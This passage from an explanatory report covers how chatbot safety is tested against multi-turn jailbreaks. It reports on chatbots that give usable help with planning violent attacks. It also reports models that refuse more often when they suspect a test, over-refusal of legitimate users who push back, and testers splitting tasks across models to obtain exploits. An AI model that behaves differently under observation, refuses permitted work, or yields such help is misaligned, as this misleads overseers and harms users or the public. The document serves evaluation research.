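Account suspensions matter most in tests that allow many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account suspended. Over 20 attempts, the attacker would succeed 33% of the time, compared with 64% without suspensions. Suspensions protect less if the attacker can open another account or switch to another model. One person in Talos's logs moved to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Suspensions can also come too late. Brinsa notes that one company suspended GAO's account only after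 the testing had ended.

Tests of finished products still find many failures. In Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, testers posed in late 2025 as people planning shootings, assassinations and bombings, and the chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of replies. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* put four consumer chatbots through multi-turn conversations about harms named in Canadian law and found that about a third of the attacks on the chatbots succeeded. Meta's chatbot assisted in 97% of replies in the first study. In the second, the auditors put one request to all four products, and Meta's blocked it before the conversation could start. Results for products, like those for models, vary with the request and perhaps the date, so a single blocked conversation is weak evidence of how a product will handle others.

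For a service such as ChatGPT, testing the model without these protections shows how well its safety training works, while testing the product with them shows what a user can get. If only the product result is available, a decline in the model's safety training can go unnoticed because a strong filter makes up for it.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did best. These figures measure what models can detect when asked, but a model in the middle of a conversation may not consider whether it is being tested.

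It isn't clear whether adversarial or longer conversations are easier to recognise as tests. Needham and colleagues, whose earlier study *EvalDetectBench* builds on, reported recognition scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. Agent tasks tend to produce long records, but they differ from chats in many other ways. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that several open models had mostly been recognising the format of benchmark questions. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score fell from 0.714 to 0.622. A natural conversation over several turns might therefore look less like a test than a one-line request does, though an implausibly stubborn user could make it look more like one.

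Models tend to refuse more often when their reasoning mentions a possible test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, as it replied to 55 harmful requests in the style of jailbreaks. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a possible test of the model's abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a possible test of the model's safety.

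The overall refusal rate was 44.7%, so even if recognizing the test caused the whole difference, it raised the rate by only ten points, and Zhuang and Aranguri had picked the requests that prompted the most talk of testing. Some of the difference probably has another cause, since a request that looks especially dangerous may make the model both refuse and suspect a test. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning. This changed how often it refused, but the paper is inconsistent about whether refusals rose or fell.

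Nayan and colleagues used a more direct method, adding a sentence to HarmBench requests and measuring the average compliance of 35 open models. Compliance was 18.0% with no added sentence, 13.2% when the sentence announced that a grader would assess the reply, and lowest, at 12.2%, when it stressed that the situation was real. They conclude that benchmarks overstate how safely models behave in deployment. These averages don't support that well, because models that behave less safely outside tests should have complied more when told that the situation was real. Both sentences may simply have made the models more careful. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in one case. This fits Abdelnabi and Salem's suggestion in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may help more readily when it sees no real consequences.

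Other experiments differ on the size of the effect. According to Bharadwaj's summary, Aranguri and Bloom argued in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026) that newer open models mention being tested more often and look safer as a result. In *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added such remarks to, or removed them from, the reasoning of eight open models and found only small changes in behaviour. Their method can't detect a suspicion that a model never writes down, and either result may not apply to closed models.

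### Why compliance isn't harm

Even when a model tries to help, its reply may be wrong or incomplete, or the user may have been able to find the same thing in a library. A rough formula separates these questions:

$$\text{added harm per request} = c \times u \times d$$

where *c* is the compliance rate, *u* is how much the help raises the user's chance of succeeding, and *d* is the damage if the user succeeds. Suppose a weak model complies with 40% of requests but raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, while a strong model complies with 5% and raises it by 20 points. Per 100 requests, the weak model adds 0.4 successful attacks and the strong one adds 1.0. The model with the much better safety score does more harm.

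Talos's logs contain examples of low and high values of *u*. The model did much of what the bulk emailer asked, but the email authentication it set up failed throughout the recorded period, and much of the work went into repairing the model's own mistakes. Novices generally ended up with tools that worked poorly and that they couldn't improve, while skilled users built highly effective ones with the same kind of help.

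Public information can still be harmful. GAO states that the information it obtained wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. If that is right, the chatbots contributed speed and organisation. Measuring that contribution properly would require a second group of investigators with the same goals and the same amount of time, but only a search engine. The design GAO describes doesn't include such a group.

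### Legitimate users who push back

A model can also pass a hard test by becoming suspicious of anyone who argues. Talos considers this the central difficulty for safeguards in security work, because a professional testing a client's network makes the same claims about permission as a criminal. Patients, journalists and novelists also have good reasons to explain themselves after a refusal.

Pushback alone is very weak evidence of who is right. The real users in Huang's data pushed back almost as often against the model's correct challenges as against its incorrect ones, though labels from a second judge model gave a wider gap (14% for correct challenges and 27% for incorrect ones). Some of the incorrect challenges were unwarranted refusals. A model that treats insistence as a sign of bad intent would have wrongly refused those users and then wrongly suspected them when they objected.

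The downside of refusing users who push back depends on how many of them are attackers. Suppose 10,000 users explain themselves after a refusal, and 100 of them mean harm. If a cautious model again refuses 95% of the attackers and 30% of the others, it stops 95 attackers and turns away 2,970 legitimate users, or about 31 for each attacker stopped. A test with only harmful requests would measure just the 95% refusal rate for attackers.

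Tests of over-refusal usually send harmless requests without any pressure. FORTRESS, the set from which Zhuang and Aranguri took their requests, pairs harmful requests in an adversarial style with harmless ones in an ordinary style, so a model could do well on both halves by refusing whatever sounds adversarial. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests, and Bonás and colleagues matched harmless requests to their harmful ones, but neither published score separately measures how a model responds when a legitimate user argues with a refusal. In Sheoran and Hao's medical test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increasingly called the user manipulative as the conversation went on. This was correct, because the user was an attacker, but nobody ran the same conversation with a worried patient who kept rephrasing a reasonable question.

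Such conversations are hard to grade because the judge has to decide whether the user's explanation was believable. *TRACE* addresses this by instructing the judge to make the best case for both an innocent and a hostile reading of the whole conversation, then rate from 1 to 10 how plausible the innocent reading is. A tester could use that rating to find the conversations in which the model should have changed its mind, and count how often it did.

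## How can pressure, strategy and length be combined in one test?

A tester can run the same harmful goals under every combination of pressure, strategy and length to learn how the three act together. Statisticians call this a *crossed* or *factorial* design. Three levels on each axis give 27 combinations, or *cells*. Comparing cells that differ on only one axis shows what that axis adds. The studies described so far mostly vary one or two axes, or change all three at once.

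### Twenty-seven versions of each request

One possible set of levels looks like this. The columns for strategy don't run from easy to hard.

| Axis | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Neutral wording | Claims of urgency | Claims of authority and an order not to refuse |
| Strategy | Plain request | Fictional setting | Unusual literary style |
| Length | Twenty one-turn conversations | Four five-turn conversations | One 20-turn conversation |

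In one cell, the tester who wants the murderer's name asks for it directly, in neutral words, in 20 separate conversations. In another, she says she is the editor, forbids the chatbot to refuse, asks for the comic play, and continues for 20 turns in a single conversation.

Every goal gets 20 replies in every cell, and the tester counts a success if any of them gives the forbidden help. A long conversation therefore has no more chances to succeed than a set of short ones, and the length axis measures only the effect of joining the turns. The attacker should see all its earlier messages and the replies at every length, so that only the target's memory differs. The tester can also score the first conversation of each set by itself to get the more usual comparison of one, five and 20 turns from the same data.

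The design has to leave out task-splitting, because a user can't split a request across several messages in a one-turn conversation. Pressure and length also overlap a little, since a user who asks for the same thing 20 times is insisting, even if the wording is neutral.

### Separating each axis from the joint effects

A *logistic regression* estimates how each feature of a test changes the log-odds of success. For this design it is

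$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{success}) = \mu + \alpha_p + \beta_s + \gamma_t + (\alpha\beta)_{ps} + (\alpha\gamma)_{pt} + (\beta\gamma)_{st} + (\alpha\beta\gamma)_{pst} + u_g$$

where μ is the log-odds in the baseline cell (neutral, plain, one-turn), and α, β and γ are what a level of pressure, strategy or length adds when the other two axes stay at baseline. The terms in brackets are *interactions*, which measure how far a combination departs from the sum of its parts. The last term, *u*, allows some goals to be easier to reach than others.

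Apart from *u*, the formula has 27 free numbers: one for the baseline, six for the separate axes, 12 for pairs of axes and eight for all three together. That is one per cell, so the full version can match any pattern of results. It is more useful to find out how many terms the tester can drop. If a version with only the first seven numbers predicts held-out goals equally well, the effects of the axes add up.

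The following figures are invented. They show the share of goals reached with plain requests in four of the cells.

| Invented data | Separate one-turn conversations | One 20-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 2% | 4% |
| Strong pressure | 5% | 40% |

The long conversation alone roughly doubles the odds of success, and pressure alone multiplies them by 2.6. If the effects added up on the log-odds scale, the two together would multiply the odds by 5.3 and succeed on 9.7% of the goals. They succeed on 40%, so the odds are 6.2 times what the separate effects predict. The interaction term is the logarithm of that ratio, 1.8. A tester who changed one axis at a time would never test pressure and length together, and would conclude that neither matters much.

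In Rodríguez Salgado's experiment, a record of harmful actions and an instruction to stay consistent each had little effect on strong models when used alone, but a very large effect when combined.

Whether pressure and length interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose 2% of requests get through at baseline, and pressure and length each multiply the odds by six. Each alone raises the rate to 11%, and both together raise it to 42%. The combined increase of 40 percentage points is far more than the sum of the separate increases, which are nine points each, but on the log-odds scale the interaction is zero. Percentage points are the better measure for estimating how many more requests would get through, while log-odds are better for testing whether pressure works differently in long conversations.

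A ceiling can make the question unanswerable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives results on suicide and self-harm with and without the system prompt that the company uses on its own website. On single messages, the prompt raised the safe rate from 99.3% to 100%. In multi-turn conversations, it raised the rate of appropriate behaviour from 60% to 94%. The prompt may matter more in conversations, or the single-turn test may have had no room to show its effect. (The two tests also use different requests.)

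### How many conversations does a cell need?

For a success rate *p* and a 95% interval that extends *d* either side, the number of independent goals needed is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

With *d* at five percentage points, this comes to 385 when *p* is 50%, 246 when it is 20% and 139 when it is 10%. The tester doesn't know the rates beforehand, so 385 is the safe choice. Each 20-turn cell then needs 385 conversations, and each one-turn cell needs 385 sets of 20 replies. The full design needs 27 × 385 × 20, or 207,900, replies from each target model. HarmBench's 400 requests are just enough to supply the 385 goals.

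A tester can run nine cells instead of the full 27 by choosing them so that each pressure level is paired with each strategy once, and each length appears equally often with every pressure level and every strategy. This only works if the three factors don't interact, because with nine cells the effect of a long conversation can't be separated from the joint effect of pressure and strategy.

Repeating a goal is less informative than adding a new one. Anthropic's new test of influence operations (coordinated campaigns of covert persuasion) has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If results within a scenario have a correlation ρ, and each scenario has *m* conversations, the sample is worth its nominal size divided by

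$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If ρ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the 160 conversations give about as much information as 29 independent ones. For a rate near 50%, the interval would be plus or minus 18 percentage points instead of 8. Repeats are still useful to a tester who cares only about those 16 scenarios.

Estimating an interaction between two axes takes more data than estimating a single rate, because the estimate combines the errors of four cells. If each cell's rate is accurate to within five points, the interaction is accurate only to within about ten. Averaging over the three levels of the remaining axis reduces this to about six, provided the interaction is the same at each level.

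In the invented table, with 385 independent goals in each cell, the interaction multiplier of 6.2 has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 17. Half of the uncertainty comes from the easiest cell, where only about eight goals succeed. The cells with the lowest success rates therefore need the most goals, but the formula for a five-point interval assigns them the fewest. At a 2% success rate, it gives 31 goals, and a tester would expect less than one of them to succeed.

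This matters for methods that stop sampling early. *Knowing When to Stop* proposes that evaluators keep testing items whose results are uncertain and stop once an estimate is precise enough. In an evaluation planned as ten runs of 200 items, this reduced the number of trials from 2,000 to between 60 and 860, a cut of 57 to 97%. *Optimal stopping*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, introduces the method as free software. A tester could use it here but would have to set the precision target for the interaction itself, because a target of five points for each rate would end sampling earliest in the cells that the interaction depends on most.

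### Controls

The attacker model, its instructions and its settings should be the same in all cells and for all targets. If the attacker refuses to write a message or drifts from its goal, the tester should record this and repeat the turn, because these failures are more likely in some cells than in others. For instance, an attacker that refuses to give orders would make strong pressure look harmless.

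Several judges should grade every reply, and people should check a sample from each combination of pressure, strategy and length. A judge that becomes harsher as transcripts get longer would make length appear to have an effect, and one that misses harmful content when it is presented as fiction would hide an effect of strategy. Fitting the regression separately for each judge shows which effects depend on the judge. Running every conversation to its full length also helps, because if conversations stop at the first success, the data collected depend on the judge that identified it.

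The design needs harmless requests in the same 27 cells, because otherwise a model that refuses everyone who argues would look robust. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest GPT-6 model, resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than earlier models did, but OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from Luna being readier to refuse in general, even when a request is legitimate.

The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones in everything but purpose. For their training data, Hu and colleagues had a model rewrite each seed question as a harmless version and a disguised harmful one, then expanded both into conversations. A tester could add pressure to both versions and run the same regression on the answers to the harmless ones. If strong pressure lowers compliance with both kinds of request equally, it has made the model more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

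### Fixed scripts or adaptive attackers?

The tester also has to decide whether to write the user's messages in advance or during the conversation. *MT-JailBench* calls these offline and online generation. Of the five attacks it compares, only Crescendo and X-Teaming use online generation.

With a fixed script, every model receives the same messages, and anyone can repeat the test. Only one clause has to change between pressure levels, so scripts are well suited to estimating the separate effects of pressure, strategy and length. But the messages don't adapt to the model's replies. A follow-up that makes sense after a refusal may make no sense after a partial answer, and this problem gets worse as the conversation goes on, so a 20-turn script probably understates what a user could do in 20 turns.

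Scripts also become outdated quickly, as the results on OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks show. The figures are the share of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 97.3% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 87.5% | 91.5% |

The biology set went from almost too hard to almost too easy in one model generation, although half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. The older models' scores are low partly because the attackers targeted earlier GPT models. Selecting scripts by testing them on a model has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues kept their strongest attack conversations only if they succeeded against one particular model, which guarantees that the conversations are hard for that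 model but not that they are hard for others.

An adaptive attacker keeps a test hard for longer because it can search for new weaknesses in each new model. But then different models no longer receive the same messages. If one model complies after an appeal to authority on the third turn, and another complies only after the attacker switches to fiction on the twelfth, the two results belong to different cells, or combinations of pressure, strategy and length. To keep the effects of these variables separate, the tester can restrict the attacker to one cell and have a classifier check each message for pressure and strategy. However, this makes the attacker weaker than one that can combine everything.

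It seems best to use scripts in all 27 cells and add adaptive attackers in a few, including one attacker with no restrictions. The scripts would show which features matter, and the unrestricted attacker would show how much a determined user could get from the model. A large gap between the unrestricted attacker's results and those in the worst scripted cell would mean the scripts had missed something important.

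### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish multi-turn tests, but neither company's tests vary the axes separately.

| Test | Who plays the user | What the score counts | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, jailbreaks | Adaptive attackers kept out of training | Whether the model withstands all *n* attempts | Number of attempts |
| OpenAI, mental health | Simulated adversarial users | Safe messages | None |
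| Anthropic, policy areas | Claude Opus 4.6, following an expert's brief | Conversations with appropriate behaviour throughout | None |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | A model without refusal training | Goals that an automatic check confirms | 400 calls to the target |

OpenAI's jailbreak score for *n* attempts is one minus ASR@N, so readers can see how robustness falls as the attacker gets more attempts. However, OpenAI's description of the test gives no turn limit, and an attempt of three turns is very different from one of 30.

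The tests also differ in what they score. OpenAI's mental health test scores individual messages, while Anthropic's policy tests score whole conversations. If each reply has an independent 97% chance of being safe, a model would score 97% on messages but 74% on ten-turn conversations, because all ten replies must be safe. Readers therefore can't use these figures to compare the two companies' models.

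An expert writes a brief for each of Anthropic's policy tests, describing the simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics. This probably makes the conversations more realistic, but it combines pressure and strategy in the same brief. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which suggests an effect of length. They also found it somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate, such as an academic exercise, which suggests an effect of strategy. The published scores can't show whether the two effects reinforce each other.

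Some samples are small. On suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of conversations and Mythos 5 in 54%, each with a margin of error of 14 points, so the results don't show which is better. Reducing the margin to five points would take about eight times as many conversations. The harmless requests in Anthropic's general safety tests are all single-turn, so the near-zero over-refusal rate (0% without a system prompt and 0.34% with one) doesn't show what happens when a legitimate user argues.

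The subject of the conversation also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A crossed design should therefore include the type of harm in the regression, because an average over all goals could hide improvement on some and decline on others.

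Anthropic gives the fullest description of the attacker's budget in its cyberattack test. The attacker has 400 calls for each task. It learns when the safeguards have blocked a message, and can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try something else. When Anthropic changed the task list for Fable 5.1, it also retested three older models, which keeps the comparison fair. But rewinding combines extra turns with restarts, so the result can't show which of them helps the attacker.

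Outside testers found an attack that scoring each conversation separately would miss. Trajectory Labs, a company hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits from Fable 5.1 and made more than 6,500 requests. It never got one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into small requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and in four of them they got an exploit by having a weaker model supply the critical steps.

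Official rules don't appear to have set these limits. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and a California transparency law, but it doesn't link its conversation lengths or the 400-call limit to either. Both companies have released newer models since these tests, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The scores above are therefore more useful as examples of method than as a current ranking.

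### Difficulty measured in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute also measures difficulty by how long its experts take to break a model's safeguards. They look for a *universal jailbreak*, which Xander Davies of the institute defines in *State of Jailbreaks* as one that lets a user carry out harmful processes requiring many exchanges with the model, so a single offensive reply doesn't count.

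In late 2025, Davies reported that this took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. The UK AI Security Institute applies its fortyfold figure only to two models and certain categories of request, while the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it more broadly as an improvement "between model generations".

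The institute's experts took six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The experts also use automation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes them sending one model thousands of automated prompts until it complied.

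Measuring the hours experts need to succeed has some advantages over measuring a success rate. The number of hours doesn't reach a ceiling as long as the experts eventually succeed, and it corresponds to time an attacker would have to spend. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so a yes-or-no result would be the same for all of them.

But the time taken by one search is a very rough measurement. If finding a jailbreak were pure luck, with the same chance of success every minute, a six-hour search would be compatible with an average search time of anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours. A ten-minute search on an older model and a seven-hour search on a newer one would be only just enough to show that the newer model was harder to break. Experts rely on skill as well as luck, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but they also learn from one model to the next, which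 would make later models look easier to break than they are.

The number of hours also depends on the testers, their tools and their access. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours without a universal jailbreak can't be compared with the institute's six hours on GPT-5.5, because the people and tasks were different. OpenAI measures part of its automated search in computing time, about 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip. That figure covers only the model under attack and can't be converted into hours of expert work.

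An expert who breaks a model in six hours has probably used insistence, disguise and long conversations, and the six-hour figure doesn't show which of them worked. If testers logged the turns, restarts and strategies used in each hour, other evaluators could reproduce the successful combination as one condition in a crossed test and find out which parts of it were necessary.
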